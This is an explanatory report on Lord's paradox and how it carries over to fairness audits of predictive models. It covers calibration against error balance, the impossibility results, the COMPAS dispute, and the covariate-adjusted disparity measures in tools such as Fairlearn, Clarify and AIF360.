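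Sander Greenland, an epidemiologist who commented on Senn's post, tried to reconcile them. He agreed that randomly assigning diets to two halls provides almost no information, because it decides only the direction of the confounding. But he doubted that this had much to do with Lord's puzzle, which was about differences between the sexes. Pearl's diagram for the two-hall version leaves out other causes of weight gain, including the hall effects that worry Senn.

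In practice, the dispute is about how the university assigned the diets. Senn (2022), in *Lauding Lord*, describes designs that would need different analyses. If the university randomly assigned half the students in each hall to each diet, it could estimate the effect of diet by comparing students who shared a hall. If it randomly assigned students to halls but served only one diet in each, it could at best estimate the joint effect of hall and diet. Even that would require assuming that students who live and eat together do not influence one another's weights.

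Senn also thinks people overlook the option of refusing to choose. In *On the level* (Senn, 2018), he says a statistician may reasonably conclude that data from two halls are too ambiguous for any analysis.

### Are the methods answering the same question?

Tennant and colleagues argue that Lord's statisticians are both trying to estimate the same thing, rather than answering different questions, and that each method goes wrong in its own way.

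They divide a change in weight into three parts. The first follows from the student's September weight, as when unusually heavy students tend to lose some of the excess. The second is random and includes errors in the scales. The third, which they call exogenous change, comes from everything else that affects weight during the year. They think a researcher who asks how something affects "change" wants to know its effect on this third part, because the other two are either already determined or beyond anyone's influence. In Lord's story, this is the direct effect of sex on June weight among students with the same September weight.

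By that standard, the second statistician subtracts the right share of the September gap in the running example. The first subtracts 4 kg too much, which exactly cancels the direct effect.

The previous section gave some results from the simulation by Tennant and colleagues. They generated 10,000 datasets of 1,000 students, in which the direct effect was 6.0 kg and men were 12 kg heavier than women in both months. In another set of simulations, they kept the direct effect at 6.0 kg but added physical activity, which was more common among men and reduced weight in both months. The table gives the median estimates in kilograms.

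| Method | Exact September weight | One noisy measurement | Average of two noisy measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change score | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adjusted for September weight | 6.0 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| With physical activity: change score | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With physical activity: adjusted for September weight only | 2.4 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| With physical activity: g-computation | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.1 |

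Comparing change scores never gives the direct effect. Adjusting for September weight gives it only if the researcher measures that weight exactly and leaves out no common cause.

Leaving out physical activity reduces the adjusted estimate from 6.0 kg to 2.4 kg for the same reason that smoking appears to protect small babies. Men are usually heavier, so a man who weighs the same as a woman in September is probably more active than most men, and she is probably less active than most women. His activity also keeps his June weight down, which hides part of the direct effect of sex.

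Adding activity to the regression would not solve this, because sex affects activity and the adjustment would remove that part of its effect. G-computation avoids the problem by modelling how sex affects activity and how both affect weight, then predicting June weights for men and women given the same September weight. It recovers the correct 6.0 kg when September weight is measured exactly, but gives 9.1 kg when the measurement is noisy. The simple adjusted analysis, with the same noise and no allowance for activity, gives 5.3 kg. It is closer because the errors from noise and from ignoring activity happen to partly cancel, so correcting only the second makes the estimate worse.

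These results also show that the two methods do not always err in opposite directions. Measurement error makes the adjusted estimate too high, while the change score is too low. But when physical activity is missing and September weight is measured exactly, both are too low. Tennant and colleagues say only that the biases "typically" oppose each other, so a researcher cannot assume the truth lies between the two estimates.

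The simulation also can't prove Pearl wrong about the first statistician. Tennant and colleagues chose the direct effect as the target, so an answer of zero is an error by definition. Pearl would say that zero is the correct total effect of sex on weight gain in the same data. Their disagreement is about whether that total effect is worth knowing.

Someone who hears that the "total effect" of sex is zero could easily think that sex makes no difference to weight. But sex affects weight long before September, and the change score subtracts that earlier effect. In the simulation, the total effect of sex on *June weight* is 12 kg, which neither statistician reports.

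The confusion can be worse when the change-score estimate is not zero. Tennant, Arnold and colleagues (2019), in *Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data*, simulated the effect of waist size on later insulin levels, with the starting insulin level as a mediator. A larger waist raised later insulin by 0.200 units in total, of which 0.050 was a direct effect. The change-score analysis gave −0.031. A researcher who read this as the effect of waist size on insulin would think that larger waists slightly reduced it, although both the direct and indirect effects increased it.

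The dietician can still use a change score, without a causal diagram, to find out whether the gap in average weight between the men and the women grew during the year. It did not. She does need a diagram to explain why the gap stayed the same or to predict what would happen if she changed the menu.

Specialists also disagree about which method is safer when researchers cannot randomise. Tennant and colleagues quote Van Breukelen, who says change scores seem less biased for groups that existed before the study, and Senn, who finds it hard to imagine a case where adjustment is biased and a change score is not. The example of students who choose a hall according to their build is such a case, so researchers still need to know how the groups came to differ, whichever method they prefer.

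### What the weights cannot settle

Holland and Rubin, Pearl, Senn, and Tennant and colleagues all accept that the data alone cannot show which of Lord's statisticians is right. The answer depends on what the researcher wants to know and on assumptions about how the data arose. Pearl told Senn that it is impossible to decide without an untestable assumption.

O'Connor's *Unraveling Lord's Paradox* (1973), a research bulletin from Lord's employer, had already traced the conflict to assumptions about what would have happened in other circumstances. He suggested that researchers could test their choice of assumptions by showing that a few known variables fully explained the groups' starting difference. For the dining halls, this would mean finding out why the students in hall B were heavier in September, which researchers can't do with only two weights per student.

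## How does Lord's paradox arise in a model's errors?

Lord never applied his paradox to a model's errors. His arithmetic applies loosely to any audit that adjusts for a covariate, and exactly to a comparison between a model's scores and the outcomes it predicts. Both applications were derived for this report, except for the steps credited to a source.

### Errors in place of grades

In Lord's example about grades and aptitude, one analyst reports the gap in grades and another adjusts it for aptitude. An error audit has the same form, with errors in place of grades and a covariate in place of aptitude. If errors rise with the covariate along parallel straight lines in the two groups, then

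adjusted gap = raw gap − b × covariate gap

where b is the increase in the error rate that goes with one more unit of the covariate within a group.

Suppose a speech recogniser gets 20% of words wrong for group B and 12% for group A, and B's recordings are 10 decibels noisier on average. If each extra decibel is associated with an error rate 0.5 percentage points higher, the gap adjusted for noise is 8 − 5 = 3 points. At 0.8 points per decibel the adjusted gap is zero, and at 1 point per decibel it is 2 points in B's favour.

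The analyst who reports the raw gap subtracts nothing for noise. Lord's first statistician could subtract the whole September gap because both weights were in kilograms, but decibels can't be subtracted from an error rate. To reproduce the dining-hall story, we need two measurements on the same scale. A predictive model has two such measurements, its score and the outcome.

### Scores in September, marks in June

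In September, a university uses a model to give each new student a score S out of 100, which predicts their exam mark Y in June. The signed error, Y − S, is positive if the student does better than the model predicted. Its average over a group is a change score, like the average weight gain of Lord's students.

An auditor can ask three questions about the scores, and each matches a calculation from the dining halls.

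| Auditor's question | Calculation | Dining-hall equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model underrate one group on average? | Average Y − S in each group | Average weight change of each sex |
| Do students with the same score get the same marks? | Regress Y on S and group | June weights of men and women who weighed the same in September |
| Do students with the same mark have the same scores? | Regress S on Y and group | September weights of men and women who weighed the same in June |

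The second question tests for calibration within groups, where people with the same score have the same outcomes in every group and those outcomes match the score. The third tests for error balance, where people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in every group.

Suppose first that each student's mark is the model's score for them plus random noise, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10. Scores average 60 in group A and 40 in group B, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. The average signed error is zero in both groups. A student with a score of 50 can expect a mark of 50 in either group, so the model is calibrated.

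A mark of 50 is below average for a student in A, probably partly because of bad luck, and above average for a student in B, probably partly because of good luck. Within each group, the variance of the scores is 100 and the variance of the marks is 100 + 100 = 200, so the regression of scores on marks has a slope of 100/200 = 0.5. Among students with a mark of 50, the average score is therefore 60 − 0.5 × 10 = 55 in A and 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 45 in B, a difference of 10 points at the same mark.

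Suppose instead that the mark reflects what a student knows and the score is the mark plus noise. Marks average 60 in one group and 40 in the other, with a standard deviation of 10. The average signed error is still zero in both groups, but the other two results swap.

| | Forecast: Y = S + noise | Measurement: S = Y + noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average signed error in A and in B | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
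| A's lead in marks at equal scores | 0 | 10 |
| A's lead in scores at equal marks | 10 | 0 |

Lord's students are a case in between, because their weights had the same spread in September and June. In the running example, men were 4 kg heavier in June than women with the same September weight, and 4 kg heavier in September than women with the same June weight. If September weight were a model's score, the model would fail both tests.

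The auditor can distinguish these cases because marks vary more than scores in the forecast case and less in the measurement case. The dietician can't do the same, because he cannot know what the students would have weighed on other food. But the auditor can't determine from the data which kind of equality the university owes its students. In the forecast case, a student from B who gets 50 can complain that the model scored people like her 10 points below students from A who did no better. The university can answer that students from B with a score of 45 go on to get an average mark of 45.

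Could a better model satisfy both of them? Let D_S be the gap between the groups' average scores and D_Y the gap between their average marks. Let b be the slope of marks on scores within each group, and c the slope of scores on marks. Then

gap in marks at equal scores = D_Y − b·D_S

gap in scores at equal marks = D_S − c·D_Y

If both gaps are zero, then D_Y = b·c·D_Y, where b·c is the square of the correlation between scores and marks within a group. So a model can pass both tests only if the groups have the same average mark or the correlation is perfect.

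### Kelley's paradox

In the 1920s the American psychologist Truman Kelley gave a formula for estimating what a person's test score would be without measurement error:

estimate = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group average

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores within the group that comes from real differences between people. In the measurement case it is 0.5, so a student who scores 50 has an estimate of 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 60 = 55 if they belong to A and 45 if they belong to B. The most accurate predictions for two people with identical results therefore differ because of their group. Wainer and Brown called this Kelley's paradox and discussed it alongside Lord's.

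Kelley's estimates are calibrated, but they lack the error balance that the original scores had. Students who get a mark of 50 have average estimates of 55 in A and 45 in B.

Khani and Liang (2020) prove a closely related result for machine learning in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*. They add the same amount of random noise to everyone's features and fit a linear regression that ignores group membership. The average signed error then differs between the groups in proportion to the difference between their average features, even with unlimited training data. If the regression can use group membership, this gap disappears, but two people who differ only in their group get different predictions.

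In the measurement case with groups of equal size, a regression that ignored group membership would have a slope of 2/3 and predict average marks of 56.7 for A and 43.3 for B. It would underrate A and overrate B by 3.3 points each. Khani and Liang found that noise widened such gaps in real data on school grades and local crime rates. Noise did not widen the gap in data on law students, where the two groups had similar averages and spreads.

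### Test bias in the 1960s and 1970s

Psychologists studying educational tests encountered this conflict half a century before machine-learning researchers. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the first quantitative definition of test bias to Anne Cleary, who, like Lord, worked at the Educational Testing Service. Cleary called a test biased if "consistent nonzero errors of prediction are made for members of the subgroup". By this definition, a test is unbiased if one regression line predicts the outcome equally well for everyone, which is calibration.

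Cleary compared the college grades of Black and white students at three state-supported institutions with their scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. She used analysis of covariance, the method of Lord's second statistician, and found little evidence of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades. Measurement error alone can produce such overprediction. In the measurement case, a line fitted to group A overpredicts the marks of group B by 10 points, although group makes no difference to the test scores of students with the same mark.

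Robert Thorndike objected to Cleary's standard and pointed out in passing that she had ignored the other regression line, which predicts the score from the outcome. In 1971 Richard Darlington put the competing standards into one notation. Each standard specifies how strongly group membership may correlate with the test score:

- Cleary's standard: r(group, score) = r(group, outcome) ÷ r(score, outcome)
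- Thorndike's standard: r(group, score) = r(group, outcome)
- Equal scores at equal outcomes: r(group, score) = r(group, outcome) × r(score, outcome)

In the forecast case with groups of equal size, outcome correlates 0.58 with group and 0.82 with score. Cleary's standard then requires a correlation of 0.71 between group and score, Thorndike's requires 0.58, and the standard of equal scores at equal outcomes requires 0.47. The actual correlation is 0.71, so the test meets only Cleary's standard. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's standards conflict unless the test predicts the outcome perfectly or the outcome is unrelated to group.

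Thorndike's standard is a compromise between the other two, with a value equal to their geometric mean. Darlington warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody". Lord's students meet Thorndike's standard exactly, because the sexes differed by the same amount, relative to the spread of weights, in both months.

### Reverse regression and unequal pay

The same disagreement arose in American disputes over pay discrimination in the 1980s. Analysts usually regressed pay on qualifications and sex to test whether women earned less than equally qualified men. In 1983 the statisticians Delores Conway and Harry Roberts proposed also regressing qualifications on pay and sex, to test whether women were better qualified than men with the same pay. This method, which became known as reverse regression, often gave a smaller gap than the usual analysis, or one in the opposite direction.

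The exam numbers show how this can happen if a 100-point index of qualifications replaces the scores and a 100-point pay scale replaces the marks. Men average 60 and women 40 on both. Suppose the employer sets pay by the index, plus random variation unrelated to sex. The usual regression correctly finds no gap, but the reverse regression finds that men are 10 points better qualified than women with the same pay, as if the employer were underpaying men.

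Now suppose the employer pays everyone exactly what their work is worth, and the index measures that worth with error. The reverse regression correctly shows no gap. The usual regression shows men earning 10 points more than women with the same index, which wrongly suggests that the employer underpays women.

The employer disregards sex in both versions, but each regression wrongly indicates discrimination in one of them. The economist Arthur Goldberger replied to Conway and Roberts in 1984 that reverse regression gives the right answer only under special assumptions about where the noise comes from. So before choosing a regression, an analyst has to know whether the noise is in the pay or in the measurement of qualifications, and a payroll file seldom contains that information.

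### The impossibility results

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a version of the conflict for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a defendant reoffends. They considered risk scores between 0 and 1 and required calibration within each group, as well as the same average score in both groups, both among people with the outcome and among people without it.

The proof is short. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who have the outcome. Let v be the average score of those members and u the average score of the rest. In a calibrated model the group's overall average score equals its base rate, so

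(1 − p)·u + p·v = p, which gives v = 1 − u·(1 − p)/p

This is v = 1 − 0.67u for a group with a base rate of 60% and v = 1 − 1.5u for a group with a base rate of 40%. The same u and v can satisfy both equations only if u = 0 and v = 1, which means that everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. So if the base rates differ, only perfect prediction meets all three conditions.

Alexandra Chouldechova proved a related result for models that sort people into two categories, such as high and low risk. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of people labelled high-risk who turn out to have the outcome. In any group,

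false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ.

*On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) shows that the conflict usually remains even if the conditions are relaxed so that only a weighted sum of the two error rates has to match. But a calibrated score with many levels need not have the same PPV in both groups once a decision-maker applies a threshold, so equal error rates may still be possible. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, work out when calibrated scores can achieve this at a chosen threshold, and construct such scores for a real set of criminal defendants. This does not contradict Kleinberg and his co-authors, whose conditions concern average scores, not errors at a threshold.

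Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, address a related conflict between calibration and the requirement that predictions be unrelated to group. They ask society to decide which causal paths from group to outcome a model may legitimately reflect. Predictions should not vary with group if the model may reflect none of these paths, while calibration is the right standard if it may reflect all of them. Their method also allows positions in between, but someone still has to judge whether each path is legitimate.

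### One threshold, different error rates

Error rates can differ between groups even if a decision-maker treats people with the same risk alike. Suppose a court has accurate risk estimates and detains everyone whose chance of reoffending is above 50%. Each defendant has a risk of either 60% or 20%, and the groups contain different proportions of each.

| | Group A: people | Group A: would reoffend | Group B: people | Group B: would reoffend |
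|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% risk, detained | 500 | 300 | 200 | 120 |
| 20% risk, released | 500 | 100 | 800 | 160 |

Of the 600 people in A who would not reoffend, the court detains 200, a false positive rate of 33%. In B it detains 80 of the 720 who would not reoffend, or 11%. The false negative rate is lower in A, at 25% compared with 57% in B. Yet the scores are calibrated, and within each row the two groups have the same risk and get the same decision. As with the noisy recordings, the gaps come entirely from the different mix of cases in each group.

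Economists call this infra-marginality. A test for a double standard should be based on people close to the threshold, or margin. An error rate also counts people far from it, and groups usually differ in how many such people they contain. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) shows that the result can point in the wrong direction. In its hypothetical example, police search one group of drivers if the chance of finding contraband is above 25% and another if it is above 30%. The rates at which they search drivers and find contraband suggest discrimination against the second group, even though it faces the more lenient standard.

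Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, conclude that gaps in error rates reflect the groups' risks more than the quality of the decisions. They imagine prosecutors starting to pursue minor drug offences, mostly against Black people. The new defendants pose little risk of violence, so the courts release them, and the false positive rate for Black defendants falls. In the table's example, charging another 500 people from A, each with a 20% risk, would lower A's false positive rate from 33% to 20% without benefiting any defendant.

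They also estimate the harm of forcing the rates to match, using data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. Police there rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If the best policy were to detain everyone with a risk above 25%, the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would be to detain white defendants with a risk above 17% and Black defendants with a risk above 31%. The courts would then detain some fairly low-risk white people and release some higher-risk Black people, whose victims would often belong to their own communities.

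Another way to equalise the rates is to make the predictions for Black defendants worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel did this by merging high-risk and low-risk Black defendants and giving each merged group its average risk. The scores stayed calibrated, but by the time the false positive rates were equal, they ranked a reoffender above a non-reoffender only 57% of the time, down from 76% and close to the 50% expected by chance. According to a later rewriting of the paper by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, Idaho's legislature considered a bill in 2019 to require equal error rates from pretrial risk tools but did not pass it.

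The same 2018 paper describes a weakness of calibration too. A bank that wants to refuse Black applicants could base its risk estimates on postcode alone. If Black and white residents of each postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated. But a creditworthy Black applicant in a poor postcode gets a bad score because the bank has chosen to ignore the information in her favour.

The chapter *Testing discrimination in practice*, from a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, defends tests that include people far from the decision threshold. A test limited to people near the threshold takes the distribution of risk as given, so the auditor never asks why so many members of one group are far from it. A gap in error rates may be the first sign of unfairness in policing, schooling or lending that occurred before the model scored anyone. This is a good reason to measure the gap, but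 it does not make the gap evidence of a double standard in the model.

### COMPAS

Broward County's courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS, mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. It rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, using a questionnaire and criminal records. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores with what defendants did over the next two years. It counted a score of 5 or more as higher risk, and a new arrest as reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts used in this table, which covers 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

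| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Scored as higher risk | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Low risk, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those scored as higher risk (PPV) | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Reoffended, among those scored as low risk | 35.0% | 28.8% |
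| All errors | 36.2% | 33.0% |

The two groups' total error rates are only three points apart, but the kinds of error differ greatly between them. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

The developer, Northpointe, rejected this in its *Response to ProPublica* and accused the journalists of several statistical errors. As Corbett-Davies and Goel recount, it argued that a fair tool should have equal predictive values, so that a label means the same thing for both races. The higher-risk label roughly meets this standard, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who received it reoffended. The low-risk label meets it less well, with rates of 35% for Black defendants and 29% for white defendants.

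ProPublica compared people with the same outcome, while Northpointe compared people with the same label. Chouldechova's equation shows how much of the gap in false positive rates follows from the difference in base rates. Suppose COMPAS had met Northpointe's standard perfectly, with the same PPV for white defendants as it had for Black defendants, and had also had the same false negative rate. The white false positive rate would then have been 27.5%, which is 17 points below the Black rate, so most of ProPublica's 21-point gap would have remained.

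ProPublica also adjusted for covariates. It used logistic regression to predict whether a defendant would get a higher-risk score, based on race, sex, age, number of prior offences, seriousness of charge and whether the defendant went on to reoffend. Black defendants were 45% more likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher-risk score. This figure applies to the regression's reference case, a man between 25 and 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend. His chance of a higher-risk score is about 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black.

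Because this regression holds the outcome fixed, it tests error balance with covariates added. ProPublica's article also contains a less-noticed test in the other direction, which holds the risk category fixed and compares how quickly Black and white defendants reoffended. Among defendants with low scores, Black defendants reoffended at a rate about 32% higher than white defendants. The difference was about 11% among those with medium scores and 9% among those with high scores.

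A reader would conclude from the first regression alone that COMPAS is too harsh on Black defendants, and from the second alone that it is too lenient. The two regressions are not exact reverses of each other, because only the first adjusts for age and criminal history, but Conway and Roberts found the same conflict in pay.

Mistakes in the data also affect the two kinds of comparison differently. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had kept some reoffenders it should have dropped, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This distorts the predictive values, because they depend on the proportion of reoffenders in the data. It barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, which ProPublica calculated separately among people who did not reoffend and people who did. The mistake therefore weakens ProPublica's main finding less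 than it weakens the figures usually cited against it. Both comparisons still rely on arrests, which are an imperfect record of crime.

### Age and the COMPAS gap

ProPublica's adjusted result depends on how it handled age. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to reconstruct the secret COMPAS formula. Northpointe's documentation describes a score that falls in a straight line with age. The researchers looked at the lowest score at each age, reasoning that the people who received it had no other risk factors. These lowest scores fell by about 0.056 points a year up to the age of 33 but only about 0.021 points a year after 50, on the raw scale that COMPAS converts into ratings from 1 to 10.

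They then subtracted this age curve from everyone's score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history and age, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error only slightly, from 0.572 to 0.562 points in a linear model and from 0.520 to 0.506 in the best of the more flexible models. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account, and that ProPublica had been misled by assuming a linear effect of age.

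That last charge is inaccurate, since ProPublica's published regression sorts defendants into three age bands. But the bands are wide, so much of the criticism still holds. On the reconstructed curve, a 26-year-old's raw score is about 0.74 points higher than a 44-year-old's, yet both fall in the same band. Black defendants had a median age of 27, compared with 33 for white defendants, so some of the effect of youth could have shown up as an effect of race.

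Conversely, a small improvement in prediction can conceal a difference that matters to defendants. A gap of about 0.2 points between two groups of equal size would be enough to reduce the linear model's error from 0.572 to 0.562. On the reconstructed curve, a gap of that size equals the effect of being almost four years younger. "Weak dependence" is a fair description of the result, but it does not rule out a racial gap at equal age and criminal history.

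Rudin and colleagues also tested a rule that uses only age and predicts that anyone aged 24 or under will reoffend. Its false positive rate was about 10 points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. These gaps were smaller than COMPAS's but ran in the same directions, even though the rule doesn't use race, income or criminal record.

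Rudin and her co-authors suggest that auditors could compare error rates within each age group instead. By that standard the age rule is fair, because it makes the same prediction for everyone of the same age. Black and white defendants aged 22, for example, would have the same false positive rate, 100%. But Rudin and her co-authors acknowledge that any policy that targets young people will still fall disproportionately on Black defendants.

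## How do fairness audits adjust for covariates in practice?

Auditors can adjust for age by comparing error rates within each age group, as Rudin and her co-authors suggested for COMPAS. Other methods use a summary measure designed for the courts, the control variables in auditing software, matched cases, or regression. The methods differ most in how they handle covariate values for which one group has few or no cases.

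### Equal decisions for similar people

Fairness researchers developed this kind of adjustment for decisions before errors. Statistical parity requires a model to make a decision, such as detaining a defendant, at the same rate in every group. Conditional statistical parity requires this only among people who are alike in certain "legitimate" factors. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, give the example of defendants with the same number of prior convictions. If d is 1 for people the court detains and 0 for the rest, g is their group and L is the legitimate factors, the condition is

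average of d given L and g = average of d given L

Unlike statistical parity, this condition allows the overall detention rates to differ. If one group has more prior convictions, a court can detain a larger share of its members and still satisfy the condition.

*Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) uses the same idea to divide a gap into a part a covariate explains and a part it does not. Its example is an imaginary university with two programmes.

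| | Women applying | Women accepted | Men applying | Men accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 800 | 15% | 200 | 25% |
| Computer science | 200 | 35% | 800 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 19% | 1,000 | 41% |

The raw gap between men's and women's acceptance rates is 22 points. The explained part is the gap that would remain if each programme accepted both sexes at the same rate. That rate is set at the midpoint of the men's and women's rates, which is 20% in medicine and 40% in computer science. The university would then accept 36% of men and 24% of women, so the choice of programme explains 12 points. The other 10 points are the gap within each programme.

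The split between the explained and unexplained parts of the gap depends on the choice of common rate. Medicine accepts 17% of its applicants overall and computer science 43%. Using those rates, the explained part grows to 15.6 points and leaves 6.4 unexplained, although women are 10 points behind in both programmes. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject these rates because most applicants to medicine are women, so bias against women has already lowered the programme's overall rate.

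The same calculation works for error rates. In the speech recogniser example, the midpoint error rates are 4.5% for clean recordings and 19% for noisy ones. With those rates, group A would have an error rate of 7.4% and group B 16.1%. Noise therefore explains 8.7 points, which is more than the raw gap of 7.2. The remaining 1.5 points are in B's favour, as they were when we standardised to an equal mix of clean and noisy recordings.

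Two groups can receive favourable decisions at the same rate and still have different error rates. Suppose half the low-income applicants in each group would repay a loan, and a bank lends to half of them. In one group it picks exactly those who would repay, and in the other it picks at random. Its decisions satisfy conditional statistical parity, but it makes no errors in the first group and misjudges about half the applicants in the second. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, criticise research on parity for neglecting such estimation errors and propose a criterion called conditional estimation parity to account for them.

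### False positive rates are already adjusted

Corbett-Davies and colleagues write the requirement of equal false positive rates in the same form as conditional statistical parity, with the true outcome Y in place of the legitimate factors:

average of d given Y = 0 and g = average of d given Y = 0

A gap in false positive rates is a gap in decisions among people who did not have the predicted outcome, so it is already adjusted for the true outcome. In the COMPAS data, the gap between Black and white defendants in the share scored as higher risk was 24.0 points overall, 21.4 among those who did not reoffend and 19.7 among those who did. ProPublica's well-known gap of 21 points is adjusted for reoffending but not for age or criminal history.

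An overall error rate does not hold the outcome fixed. Suppose a model has a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups, but 20% of one group have the outcome and 50% of the other. The overall error rates are 16% and 25%. This nine-point gap disappears when the auditor compares false positive and false negative rates separately.

An auditor who adjusts false positive rates for age holds both the outcome and age fixed. This is often sensible, but each further condition leaves fewer cases to compare.

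### Conditional demographic disparity

The true outcome is often unknown for some people. A bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, so it can't calculate a complete set of error rates. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, recommend a measure based on decisions rather than true outcomes. They intended it as standard statistical evidence for discrimination cases under European Union law, and they credit the underlying test to Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders.

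Let D be a group's share of the people who were rejected, and A its share of the people who were accepted. The group's demographic disparity is D − A, which is positive if the group makes up more of the rejected than of the accepted. To get the conditional demographic disparity, the analyst calculates D − A within each stratum and averages the results, weighting each stratum by the number of people in it:

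conditional demographic disparity = [n₁(D₁ − A₁) + n₂(D₂ − A₂) + …] ÷ n

Suppose a bank's model decides on 800 loan applications.

| | Women accepted | Women rejected | Men accepted | Men rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 80 | 20 | 240 | 60 |
| Lower income | 90 | 210 | 40 | 60 |
| All | 170 | 230 | 280 | 120 |

Women are 230 of the 350 rejected applicants (66%) and 170 of the 450 accepted applicants (38%), so their demographic disparity is 0.28. Among applicants with higher incomes, women are 25% of both the rejected and the accepted, so the disparity is zero. Among those with lower incomes, women are 78% of the rejected and 69% of the accepted, a disparity of 0.09. The two income strata are the same size, so the conditional demographic disparity is the average of their disparities, about 0.04. Most of the original disparity came from the difference in incomes.

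In Berkeley's six largest departments, Wachter and colleagues found that women were 46% of rejected applicants and 32% of admitted applicants, a disparity of 0.14. After conditioning on department, the shares were 40% and 42%, a disparity of −0.02.

The measure can also describe errors if wrong outputs take the place of rejections and correct outputs take the place of acceptances. Group B accounts for 66% of the speech recogniser's errors and 48% of its correct transcripts, a disparity of 0.18. Conditioning on noise changes the disparity to −0.03.

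These numbers are harder to interpret than differences in rates, because they depend on the sizes of the groups. If p is the group's share of all applicants and q is the overall acceptance rate, then

D − A = (gap in acceptance rates) × p(1 − p) ÷ [q(1 − q)]

Suppose a bank accepts 50% of applicants from a protected group and 60% of everyone else. On Wachter and colleagues' measure, the disparity is 0.10 if the group makes up half the applicants but 0.02 if it makes up 5%, although each member is at the same disadvantage. This is awkward because they criticise another legal test, based on whether most of the disadvantaged people belong to the protected group, for giving small minorities less protection. Their measure has no fixed 50% threshold, but a court that set any single threshold for it would bring back part of the problem.

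Wachter and colleagues want judges to see the size of a disparity and decide in context whether it is acceptable, so they do not propose a threshold. They also prefer this kind of summary to a significance test, because even a trivial disparity can be statistically significant in a large dataset.

### Control variables in auditing software

Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups*, part of the manual for an open-source Python library, explains how to adjust an audit with "control features". The user chooses a performance measure, such as accuracy or the false positive rate, and names the columns that contain the demographic group and the covariate. The software calculates the measure for each group at each value of the covariate. It also gives the largest difference between groups at each value, but does not combine these differences into one adjusted gap. Control features are optional, and without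 them the audit gives raw gaps.

The manual's own example shows that such a difference can come from very few cases. It has 30 cases, three demographic groups and a covariate with values H and L. At H, the largest difference in accuracy between two groups is 55 points, because the model was right about three of the four cases in one group and one of the five in the other. One more mistake in the first group would have cut the difference to 30 points. Fairlearn advises users who divide their data this way to print the number of cases in each cell. It also recommends "particular caution" with covariates such as income, which past discrimination may have affected.

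Clarify, the auditing tool from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, takes the other approach and reports a single number, conditional demographic disparity. AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity in Predicted Labels (CDDPL)* gives this as the weighted average described above, applied to a model's predictions. The calculation does not use the true labels, so it measures disparity in decisions, not errors.

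Strata in which everyone gets the same decision can distort this number. If a stratum has no accepted applicants, women's share of the accepted is zero divided by zero, which Amazon's published code sets to zero. If the model rejects everyone in a stratum of six women and four men, women are 60% of the rejected and, by this convention, 0% of the accepted, so the code records a disparity of 0.6 against women. If the model accepted all ten, the code would record 0.6 in women's favour. Such strata are usually small and have little weight individually, but an auditor who conditions on a covariate with many values may create many of them.

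AWS stopped accepting new Clarify customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can still use it, but AWS's *Clarify availability change* says that no new features are planned. As a replacement, it recommends calculating the bias measures with general-purpose Python libraries, because the measures are "standardized arithmetic". Auditors who do so will have to choose their own rule for empty cells.

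They should also check what a ready-made function calculates. AIF360, a fairness toolkit that originated at IBM, has a function called "conditional demographic disparity", but it doesn't take a separate covariate as an input. The documented formula averages D − A over the demographic groups themselves. For the bank's applicants, those values are 0.28 for women and −0.28 for men. There are 400 of each, so the average is zero, as it would be for any two groups of equal size, however differently the bank treated them.

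### Matching cases across groups

An auditor can also pair each case from one group with a case from the other that has the same covariate values, then compare errors across the pairs. If e is 1 when the model is wrong about a case and 0 when it is right,

matched gap = average over pairs of (e for the case from B − e for the case from A)

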